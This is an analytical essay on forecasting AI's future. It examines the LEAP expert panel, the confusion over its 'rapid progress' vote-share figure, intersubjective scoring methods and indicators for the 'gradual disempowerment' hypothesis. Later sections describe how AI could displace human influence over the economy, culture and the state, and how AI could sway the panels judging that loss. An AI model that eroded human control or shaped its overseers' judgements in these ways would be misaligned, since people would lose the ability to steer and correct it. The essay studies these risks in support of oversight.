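One option is to set a threshold, which keeps the mathematics the same but makes each indicator's value depend on where the threshold lies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a government will let AI decide appeals without human review by 2030. A forecaster thinks AI will make between 20 and 60% of that government's decisions in 2050 if this happens, and between 10 and 50% if it doesn't, with every percentage in each range equally likely.

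| Question about 2050 | If AI decides appeals | If it does not | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30% of decisions? | 75% | 50% | 5% |
| More than 50% of decisions? | 25% | 0% | 25% |

The indicator seems five times as informative at the higher threshold, although the forecaster's beliefs about the future are the same. The choice of deadline has a similar effect. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of this disagreement is about timing, but a deadline of 2100 makes it look like a disagreement about whether the displacement will happen.

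Forecasting a measured quantity avoids the need for a threshold. An indicator's value is then how much its answer would reduce the forecaster's expected CRPS penalty. In the example, the penalty falls from 7.2 to 6.7 percentage points, or by about 8%. Forecasters could also predict the share in 2032 or 2035 conditional on each answer, and organisers could score those predictions long before 2050. The early scores would be imperfect evidence about the conditional forecasts for 2050, but a question about extinction offers nothing comparable. It is hard to find a published number that captures what people mean by AI taking over decisions.

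A **later panel verdict** can cover concepts that nobody measures. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the Institute's expert panel, gives an example, a question about what share of panelists will say that AI progress has been "rapid". If a tree ended in such a verdict, all its links could be scored on a fixed date. But the links would then predict the panel's opinion, which a well-publicised indicator could change even if it had little effect on the world. People's views on AI risk also seem to depend on their peers' views. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds.

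## Letting an expert panel decide how fast AI progressed

Whether AI progress between 2025 and 2030 was slow or rapid depends on how people weigh many different abilities, so no published number will answer the question. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use panel resolution, which settles a question by what a named group of people later says. In December 2030, it will ask its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to choose which of three descriptions best matches what happened. Until then, forecasters can predict how the panel will vote. LEAP also forecast METR's time horizons and the share of work hours that AI assists.

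### The panel and its surveys

The Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey its members every month for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 AI policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on it. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy.

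Policymakers often consult experts, who rarely state their expectations precisely enough for anyone to check. The Institute repeats some questions each year to see how views change. It also asks about both near and distant dates to find out whether people who are accurate in the short run hold different views about the long run.

Probabilities are scored with the Brier score. For most quantities, panelists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, and the penalty for the 25th and 75th depends on whether the outcome falls above or below them. If the outcome is 20, a 25th percentile of 30 loses 7.5 points and one of 10 loses 2.5, so panelists do best by naming the value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. Averaging this penalty over every percentile would give half the CRPS. When panelists give a single number, the penalty is the squared error. All three rules are proper,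 but Murphy and colleagues warn that large prizes for the top performers can still tempt people to exaggerate.

The Institute prefers to resolve questions with published data. If the data are missing, it will ask panelists to estimate the true value on the resolution date. Even a question about sales figures can require a vote. In one wave, for example, forecasters predicted how much revenue from newly approved drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. If the Institute's staff cannot tell whether AI played a significant part in finding a drug, at least five outside specialists will decide by majority.

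### Three descriptions of 2030

The descriptions cover what AI can do, whether or not people use it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than that person's 2025 salary for the same working time.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human can outperform AI |
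| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions | Fast improvements to existing technology | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any US home as well as most people | Do it anywhere in the world and fix the plumbing too |

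Forecasters predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The middle half of the experts' answers for rapid progress ranged from 10% to 30%.

The result will depend partly on who votes. The Institute told forecasters that the panel was 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry staff and 35% policy experts, and it promised to recruit a panel with that mix if the membership changed significantly. But among the 339 experts, the shares were 22%, 20%, 22% and 35%, in the same order. This may matter little, because the four groups gave similar forecasts. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. The Institute corrects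 for this when it reports average forecasts, but it mentions no correction in the rule for the 2030 vote.

### A share of votes is not a probability

When Murphy and colleagues published these results in November 2025, they reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, pointed out that the experts had predicted a share of votes. An election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. A forum writer known as titotal then showed that the report had mixed up three questions:

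- How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- How likely is it that most panelists will say so?
- What share of panelists will say so?

Suppose a forecaster thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the forecaster expects 90% of panelists to recognise it. If it does not, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The average share is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

LEAP's rule uses squared error, so the best answer is the average, 36%. Under absolute error, which is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, the best answer would be the median. The median is 20% because there is a 77% chance that the share will be 20%.

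| What the forecaster states | Best answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 23% |
| Chance that most panelists say "rapid" | 23% |
| Share who say "rapid", under squared error | 36% |
| Share who say "rapid", under absolute error | 20% |

The top two answers match only because this forecaster trusts the majority to be right. If there were also a 10% chance that most panelists would wrongly call slower progress "rapid", the chance of a majority answering "rapid" would rise to 31%.

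Working backwards from the published 23% is harder still, because the same answer fits very different beliefs.

| Share saying "rapid" if it happens | Share saying "rapid" if it does not | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

Forecasters can use the same number for the probability of an event and the share of experts who will say it happened only if they expect the panel to be unanimous and correct. In Bouchard's example, people forecast what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a volcano has erupted. Nearly every possible result is close to 0% or 100%, so if forecasts are scored by squared error, someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance should answer 51%. But experts will probably disagree far more about AI progress than about an eruption.

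These calculations also assume that panelists answered the question as written. The descriptions fill about three pages, so it is easy to lose track of the opening sentence, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. The Institute had already dropped a question about AI in classrooms because people understood it in opposite ways.

By early December 2025 the Institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but nobody can tell how many panelists gave their own probability of rapid progress instead.

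### Why ask about the vote at all?

Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, defended asking people to predict the panel's vote. He argued that experts may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so the Institute can score forecasts of the vote but not forecasts of the scenario itself. He also argued that this approach separates a forecaster's own view from the group's. Someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast what their peers will say, and the Institute can reward them for getting it right.

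titotal agreed that scoring mattered but doubted that one question could separate the two views. A forecaster might answer 50% because rapid progress is a coin toss and the panel will judge it correctly, or because the panel will vote more or less at random. titotal suggested asking panelists for their own probability of rapid progress, without scoring it, and adding questions about the panel that can be scored.

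One of those questions could be how likely it is that at least half of the panelists will choose "rapid". The forecaster in the example would say 23%, and the Institute could grade that with a Brier score after the vote. Asking for percentiles of the share who choose "rapid" would work less well. The forecaster sees a 77% chance that the share will be 20%, so the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles would all be 20%, and the answer would not show the possibility of rapid progress.

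### How slow is "slow"?

Bouchard originally objected to the scenario descriptions. Even the slow scenario includes AI that can do half of all day-long freelance software jobs and robots that can load a dishwasher. Bouchard called this AGI or nearly AGI, and objected that panelists had no way to say that progress would be slower. Putting so much progress at the bottom of the scale might also lead them to expect faster progress.

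Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, replied that the slow scenario is the "best matching" one for any slower progress, just as the rapid scenario is for any faster progress. Adding scenarios would have made the survey more tiring. Some respondents had complained of the opposite problem, that AI could already do everything in the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the Institute, argued that if experts had thought "slow" set a very high bar, they would have expected more than 28% of the panel to choose it.

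Bouchard answered that the effect of a question's wording can't be measured from only one version of the question. In a 2023 survey by the same Institute, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of rare events for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million. Murphy said that LEAP would include tests of such effects.

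Events since then give each side some support. By early 2026, METR's 50% time horizon had passed 8 hours, which meets the software part of the slow scenario, although METR's tasks are not freelance jobs. But in December 2025, forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. In 2030, AI might write software at the level of the rapid scenario while robots fall short of the slow one. The Institute's instructions leave each voter to decide how much weight to give the robots.

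### AGI by majority vote

In spring 2026 the Institute asked about a majority verdict instead of a share. Panelists gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means an AI system on the market that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

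The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would ever agree. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. Because these dates assume the panel eventually agrees, the experts' overall chance of agreement by 2050 is about 40% (80% × 50%), and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These overall chances are approximate because each median may come from a different person.

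A clear definition gives the voters less to argue about than a choice between "moderate" and "rapid". But the panel is only certain to run until 2028, so a forecast for 2050 is partly a guess about who will be on it by then.

The same survey repeated a question from the first wave that the Institute does not intend to resolve, because it considers the answer inherently subjective. Panelists compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of past technologies on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (of the century), and agriculture at level 9 (of the millennium). Level 10 is for events like the rise of humans.

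| Average expected level, for people who answered both times | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

In 2026 the experts as a group gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. The averages in the table follow the same people, so new recruits cannot explain the rise. Experts and superforecasters now expect more from AI, or perhaps they read the levels differently, but nobody can say whether their new forecasts are more accurate.

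### Early signs of accuracy

No overall accuracy scores for LEAP seem to have appeared yet, and most of its questions are not due to resolve for years. The first comparisons suggest that panelists underestimated progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and AI passed that soon after the survey closed. By May, METR's time horizon had almost reached the experts' forecast for the end of 2026. Fast progress would show up early on both questions, so they are a poor guide to the panel's overall accuracy.

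The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed an earlier tournament after 38 questions had resolved, and also found that participants had underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less.

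### Scoring forecasters against each other

A panel's vote at least gives forecasters a date on which they will get a score. Some methods need no later event and reward people for predicting other forecasters' answers. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend adding such "intersubjective" measures to ordinary accuracy scores for topics like long-range scenarios, where feedback comes slowly or never.

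In 2021, Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring, which uses separate groups of skilled forecasters. Each forecaster predicts another group's median forecast and scores better the closer they come. If the other group is competent and trying to find the truth, and nobody knows which way it will err, a forecaster's best prediction of that median is their own best estimate of the true answer.

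Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this method on questions that did resolve. People rewarded for predicting others' forecasts were about as accurate as those rewarded under an ordinary proper scoring rule, and both groups beat people with no reward for accuracy. The researchers also used the method to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Nobody can check those estimates directly because only one set of policies took effect.

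The method fails when a forecaster knows something that the others do not. Suppose someone has good private evidence that an event has a 60% chance, but expects the other group to say 20%. If the group says 20%, an honest forecast of 60% gets a squared-error penalty of 0.16, while a forecast copied from the group gets no penalty. If the event then happens, the honest forecast has the better Brier score (0.16, against 0.64 for the copied one), but the forecasters have already received their rewards.

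Scoring forecasters against each other also fails to penalize mistakes they share. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave almost the same median forecast for METR's time horizon. Each group would have looked excellent if scored against the other, even though both seem to have underestimated the time horizon.

Self-resolving markets try to find a better stand-in for the truth than a group of equals. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, people report their forecasts one after another, and each can see the earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with some fixed probability. The organiser then pays all but a few participants according to how well their forecasts match the final one. If p is a participant's forecast and r is the final forecast, the payment rises and falls with

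r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

This is the logarithmic score with r in place of the outcome and the sign reversed so that higher is better. The final forecaster has seen everyone else's reports as well as their own evidence, so r should contain more information than p.

Participants get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, because on average they should expect better information to leave their forecast unchanged. Suppose a participant gives an event a 30% chance. They see a 20% chance that later evidence will raise the final forecast to 70%, and an 80% chance that it will lower it to 20%, so the average is still 30%. Reporting 30% gives an expected score of −0.61, while reporting 20%, the most likely final forecast, gives −0.64.

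The random ending matters because a participant who knew they were last would have no later, better-informed participant whose report they could try to match. If the market has a 10% chance of closing after each report, every report has a 73% chance of being followed by at least three more.

Srinivasan and colleagues support the design with a mathematical argument about how rational participants would behave, but the argument depends on later participants using their evidence. If everyone expects the final forecast to be 10% whatever the evidence suggests, a person who believes 30% scores −0.44 for reporting 30% and −0.33, the better score, for reporting 10%. Each participant then has a reason to report 10%, and the final forecast contains no information. Researchers can look for this problem by running such markets on questions that will resolve and comparing the final forecasts with the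 outcomes.

Reciprocal scoring suits a panel like LEAP better than a market does, because the panel's members answer separately and a market needs them to take turns. The Institute lists reciprocal scoring among the methods it might use for future questions. It also plans to use some intersubjective method to encourage honest votes on the three scenarios in December 2030. The forecasters' scores will depend on the panel's vote, and the voters' rewards will depend on one another's answers, so neither will correct a mistaken view of how fast AI progressed if most panelists share it.

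## Forecasting gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over society without any AI trying to seize power. Forecasters have no agreed descriptions of this outcome to compare with what happens, as LEAP's forecasters do for slow, moderate and rapid progress. AI may also influence the people who eventually judge whether disempowerment has occurred.

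### How people could lose influence

According to Kulveit and colleagues, societies serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and institutions need people's work and cooperation, so they can't neglect people too badly. If AI does the work, that need disappears, and deliberate steering becomes harder too.

**The economy.** People earn money by working and spend it on what they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product, so firms have a strong reason to serve consumers. If AI does the same work more cheaply, competition will push firms to use it and less money will reach workers. AI may also start choosing investments, suppliers and employees. The economy could keep growing, and people could become richer while losing their say in what it produces. In a more extreme version, AI outbids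 people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities.

**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed. AI systems remove this limit because they can create ideas and pass them to each other. They can also test many versions of a message to find the most persuasive one, faster than societies learn to resist it.

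Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and soldiers can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI profits and automated its police could also become less responsive. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI advice about which laws to pass.

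"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that when people lose influence in one area, they lose it in others too. For example, companies that profit from AI can lobby governments and influence public opinion. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to rely on the government for money, while it no longer needs their taxes.

### Why early data cannot test the links

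Suppose people start with 100 points of influence over the economy and 100 over the state, and lose 2 points of each in the first year. What happens next depends on how the two are linked:

- If they reinforce each other, each year's loss is 2 points plus a tenth of what people have already lost in the other area.
- If they check each other, each year's loss is 2 points minus that tenth. This could happen if voters who lost income demanded new protections.
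- If there is no link, the loss stays at 2 points a year.

| Points lost in each area | Check each other | No link | Reinforce each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| After 10 years | 13.0 | 20.0 | 31.9 |
| After 15 years | 15.9 | 30.0 | 63.5 |

After three years, the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart with any realistic measure. After 15 years, people have lost most of their influence in one case and less than a sixth of it in another.

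If both kinds of influence fell together, that would not prove that they reinforce each other. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the same competitive pressures act on companies and governments, and those pressures alone could cause both declines. A better test would use a change that directly affects only one area. For example, if some countries passed laws protecting jobs from AI and similar countries did not, researchers could check whether voters kept more political influence where the jobs survived.

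### Indicators that point both ways

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring labour's and AI's shares of the economy, and how much money AI spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking how much popular content people still create and how deep their relationships with AI become. Their political measures include the complexity of laws and AI's role in courts, policymaking and security. They acknowledge that many of these systems have no outside reference point, and they leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

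Adoption figures cannot capture that distinction. A programmer who uses AI to write all their code may be building things they couldn't have built alone, or approving code they don't understand. Most of the proposed indicators have the same problem.

| Indicator that rises | How AI might be empowering people | How AI might be displacing them |
|---|---|---|
| Company decisions made mainly by AI | Managers set the goals and delegate routine choices | Managers approve whatever AI proposes |
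| Popular content created by AI | More people can make the films they imagine | AI determines what gets made and seen |
| Close relationships with AI | Shy people practise and then make friends | People withdraw from each other |
| Complexity of laws | AI explains the law to anyone who asks | Nobody can follow the law without AI |
| Use of AI in courts | More people can afford to bring a case | Judges sign AI's drafts unread |

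Unsupervised AI spending looks like a more promising measure because it includes only purchases that nobody checks. But it would also rise if a company let AI reorder printer paper, which takes no important decision away from anyone.

Counting how often people overrule AI is not enough either. Imagine two benefits offices where officials overrule the AI in 2% of cases, and only when it is wrong. In one office, the AI is wrong in 2.5% of cases and officials catch four out of five mistakes. In the other, it is wrong in 20% of cases and they catch one in ten. An auditor could tell the offices apart by planting 100 wrong recommendations in each. Officials would catch about 80 in the first and about 10 in the second.

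This test comes much closer to measuring human control, but auditors will mostly plant the kinds of mistakes they already know about. Officials who notice a mistake may also let it through because they fear being blamed for overruling the AI. Even an office that catches every error may be pursuing goals that citizens had no part in choosing.

### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income is the easiest of the proposed indicators to forecast, because the US government has published it for decades. One version divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes both amounts every quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts the share at 49.6% for the third quarter of 2026, citing Commerce Department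 data.

The article adds that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, but the 1929 figure in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* is 49.5%.

| Period | Employees' share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5% |
| 1970 | 58.4% |
| 2000 | 56.6% |
| 2014 | 52.2% |
| 2020 | 54.6% |
| 2022 | 51.7% |
| 2025 | 50.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% |

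The share fell by 4.9 points between 2000 and 2022, before chatbots came into wide use, and by another 2.1 points after that. The recent fall is faster than the long-run average but slower than the fall from 2020 to 2022.

By a different official measure, which covers businesses outside farming, labour's share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said that the share had stayed between 60 and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that labour's share has been stable at around 60% for over a century. If people's economic influence follows this indicator,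 that influence had been declining for two decades before generative AI arrived.

Economists and journalists explain the fall in workers' share of income in several ways. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind the fall to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. He thinks AI has so far only concentrated the gains in fewer firms. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) points to workers' weaker bargaining position over the past five years. The AI boom could also lower the share before AI replaces anyone, if profits at companies that sell chips and data centres grow faster than wages. Researchers could test each explanation by checking what else it predicts.

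| Explanation | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| AI is replacing workers | The share falls most in industries that use AI heavily |
| Older automation | Industries that use little AI show similar falls |
| Weaker bargaining position | Pay lags behind productivity even where AI is rare |
| Concentration in fewer firms | Firms with low labour shares grow, while the share inside a typical firm changes little |
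| Profits from building AI | Most of the fall comes from AI suppliers |

Several of these could be true at once, and some may be temporary. Roytburg notes that a few technology firms captured the early gains of the 1990s boom and that wage growth followed. Employees' share of gross domestic income rose from 55.0% in 1997 to 56.6% in 2000.

Even if AI caused the whole fall in labour's share of income, the fall would not show whether workers were better or worse off. Suppose total income is 100 and workers receive 50. If AI makes workers more productive, total income might rise to 125 and their pay to 60. If AI replaces some of them instead, total income might stay at 100 while pay falls to 48. Labour's share is 48% in both cases, but workers earn 20% more in the first and 4% less in the second.

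Kulveit and colleagues could fairly answer that workers have lost *relative* influence in both cases, as their hypothesis predicts. But people can also gain influence in ways the indicator doesn't capture. An accountant who leaves a firm to run a one-person practice with AI gains control over their work but lowers the share, because employee compensation excludes self-employed income. Workers whose pension funds own AI companies also receive some of the profits, although owning shares through a fund may give them little say in what the companies do.

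Wages could be even more misleading. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI automates the first tasks, then collapse before it automates the last ones. A forecaster who expected disempowerment to lower wages could therefore look wrong for years even as disempowerment was happening.

### A dashboard and a power index

The website *Tracking AI Influence* presents indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society, alongside recent news. It aims to track the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. However, AI's influence can grow without people's influence shrinking, just as a good adviser can affect many of a person's decisions and leave them more in control of their life. A dashboard for disempowerment would need to show what people can still decide, change or refuse. News can explain why an indicator moved, but stories about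 AI taking over a task are more likely to attract attention than stories about people keeping one.

The AI Power Disparity Index, proposed in 2025, concerns power between groups of people. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. They treat power as a relationship in which one group's wishes affect what another does, and describe it along six dimensions:

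- **Bases:** the resources a group has, such as data or money.
- **Means:** how it uses them, for instance by passing a law or funding research.
- **Scope:** which of the other group's actions it can affect.
- **Degree:** how much it changes the probability of those actions.
- **Two costs:** what it costs one group to exert influence and the other to comply.

With four groups, there are 12 relationships to measure, because a government's power over technology companies differs from the companies' power over the government. Measuring each relationship on six dimensions gives 72 entries. Kim and colleagues doubt that a single number could summarise a group's total power, so their proposed index would work much like a dashboard, with profiles of each group, assessments of each relationship and a written report.

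The index has no values yet. To choose the indicators, the team recommends a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing, though stable answers can still be wrong. Anonymity makes it harder for powerful participants to dominate, which matters because the experts would come from the groups whose power the index measures. Kim and colleagues also concede that indicators can be poor proxies. For example, counting a company's press releases does not fully capture its ability to set the political agenda.

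This index could help test whether AI is concentrating power in a few companies. It would be less useful for tracking gradual disempowerment because its definition of power covers only human actors. If a company's managers began approving every AI recommendation unread, the company would keep its money, data and influence over government. The index would still count that power as the technology sector's, even though people at the company no longer decided how to use it.

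### When AI influences the judges

Forecasters could avoid choosing indicators by asking a panel in 2040 whether people had kept their influence over society, but the panel might say yes because AI had changed what its members considered influence to be. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want, and that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have made little sense to many earlier societies. They also warn that disempowerment could cause harms that people fail to recognise. Kim and colleagues discuss a related idea from political theory, the power to shape preferences so that people accept decisions as natural or inevitable. Their framework can cover some of this power, and one of their examples is a social media company that changes people's political beliefs. But the experts who choose the framework's indicators could be influenced in the same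 way.

Suppose that before the vote, people seem equally likely to have kept or lost their influence. A panel that AI has not influenced would say "kept" 90% of the time if they had kept it and 10% of the time if they had lost it. A "kept" verdict from this panel should raise the probability that they kept it from 50% to 90%. If AI's influence means that the panel would say "kept" 70% of the time after a loss, rather than 10%, the same verdict should raise the probability only to 56%.

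Organisers could check for changing standards by asking panels to rate the same imaginary cases every few years. One case might be a town council that follows AI's advice in nine votes out of ten. If panels rated its residents as more powerful each time, their standards would have changed. Such a change would not prove manipulation, because people might have learned that such councils serve residents well.

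A randomised experiment could measure AI's influence on opinion without anyone having to judge the outcome. Researchers could give people an AI assistant, randomly assign it to argue for or against a policy, and measure how far their opinions move. Because the two groups hear opposite arguments, the assistant can't be leading both towards the truth. Repeating the experiment with new participants and the latest AI would show whether AI's ability to move opinion was growing.

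### A forecast both sides could sign

Suppose someone who believes the hypothesis and someone who doubts it agree on four questions about the United States in December 2026. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Will this be true in 2030? | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' share of gross domestic income is below 48% for the year | 65% | 30% |
| Since 2025, labour's share has fallen at least 2 points more in the third of industries that used AI most in 2026 than in the third that used it least | 70% | 25% |
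| Officials at ten named agencies catch a share of planted AI errors at least 10 points lower than in 2027 | 65% | 25% |
| An AI assistant on a randomly chosen side moves opinion at least 25% further than in 2027 | 60% | 30% |
| All four | 35% | 2% |

From 2000 to 2025, employees' share fell by an average of 0.23 points a year. At that pace, it would go from 49.6% to about 48.7% in 2030, so a figure below 48% would mean a faster fall. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has revised its figure for 2024 from 51.9% to 51.4%, so the signatories should agree in advance which version to use, such as the figure published on 31 December 2031. They would also have to name the survey that ranks industries by AI use and find someone to run the error and opinion tests in both years. If a test didn't take place, they would cancel that question.

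The forecast would settle much of the argument about what is happening now. If employees' share dropped below 48% but fell no faster in industries that use AI heavily, the believer could no longer cite the drop as a sign of AI replacing workers. If officials caught fewer planted errors, the sceptic could no longer say human review was working as well as before.

If all four things happened, someone who had found both signatories equally credible should be about 95% confident that the believer has the better model of 2030. If at least one did not happen, that person should favour the sceptic, but with only about 60% confidence, because the believer had also expected at least one not to happen.

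The two could still disagree about what comes next. Four years is probably too short to show whether losses in different areas reinforce each other. The sceptic could accept all four results and argue that voters will demand changes once they notice the problem. The believer could reply that voters may be unable to by then.

They might also disagree about timing. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. Someone with those expectations could see all four questions resolve "no" in 2030 and have little reason to change their mind.

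## What is lost when a broad forecast is split into questions

The believer and the sceptic could agree on a forecast only after replacing gradual disempowerment with four narrower questions. The case against decomposition, as forecasters call this step, rests on four claims:

- What matters is how the indicators move together, and separate scores ignore that.
- Someone has to choose the indicators before anyone knows what form the change will take.
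- Nobody scores the link between the indicators and the target concept.
- Questions that are easy to resolve crowd out the ones that matter.

### Why forecasters split questions

The defence of decomposition starts from a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Karger and colleagues point out that short-run questions resolve quickly but may have little to do with a long-run danger, while the questions policymakers care about can take decades to resolve. In the example given in *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020), a forecaster can estimate the chance that a skirmish with the Chinese navy will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year, but policymakers would rather know how far China will threaten US interests over the coming decades. That broader question fails the "clairvoyance test" because even someone who could see the whole future would have to ask what counts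 as a threat.

Their solution is a question cluster: a set of short-term questions that each resolve clearly and each bear on a distant scenario in a different way. For a scenario in which a "Triumphant China" dominates the world in 2050, they suggest questions like these:

- Will China control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020?
- Will China's economy grow by more than 10% in 2023?
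- When will China's state television network have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America, a US government broadcaster?

If the forecasts on such questions all moved the same way, a government could adjust its strategy before any of the events happened. Varied questions keep one misleading sign from counting too much. Page and colleagues built Foretell on a simplified version of this idea, which later grew into issue decomposition.

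Narrow questions also expose mistakes that broad forecasts hide. When Tetlock had political experts answer questions that could resolve, events they called certain happened only 80% of the time. Tetlock and colleagues later complained that reviewers had exaggerated how badly the experts did, but anyone can check that complaint against the scores. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to show that rounding probabilities to the vague verbal categories analysts often use makes them less accurate. Showing this required forecasts that resolved. Someone who predicts that AI will gradually take over the work of institutions can repeat the prediction in 2030, 2040 and 2050 without ever being scored as wrong.

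Sometimes a broad question even fails to reveal what people know. Suppose someone has tossed two coins, and two traders in a prediction market have each seen one of them. If the only question is whether the coins match, both traders have to say 50%, whatever they saw. If the market also has a question about each coin, the traders' answers together establish whether the coins match. Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan (2012), in *Designing Informative Securities*, show that an organiser may need to let traders express information that the organiser has no direct interest in.

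There is some evidence that splitting improves forecasts too. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an AI system answer three to five subquestions before forecasting each of 500 main questions. The average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The subquestions also brought extra research, some of it two days more recent, so splitting may not explain all of the improvement. The result may not apply to broad forecasts, because the main questions were already precise and resolved within about three months.

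### Indicators that move together

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast three signs of disempowerment for 2030: employees' share of income drops below 48%, officials catch fewer planted AI errors, and AI assistants get better at changing people's opinions. Both give each sign a 50% chance. Ana thinks the three are independent. Ben thinks they share one underlying cause, so he gives 45% to all three happening, 45% to none happening, and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the six mixed outcomes.

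Whatever happens, Ana and Ben both get a Brier score of 0.25 on each separate question, even though they disagree about whether people lose influence in several areas together, which is a central part of the hypothesis.

Scoring the combined outcome distinguishes Ana's forecast from Ben's. Ana gave a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%, to all three signs appearing, and Ben gave 45%. If all three appear, Ana's logarithmic penalty, the negative natural logarithm of her probability, is 2.08, and Ben's is 0.80.

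| Outcome | Ana's probability | Ana's penalty | Ben's probability | Ben's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three signs | 12.5% | 2.08 | 45% | 0.80 |
| None | 12.5% | 2.08 | 45% | 0.80 |
| One particular mixture, such as only the first | 12.5% | 2.08 | 1.7% | 4.09 |

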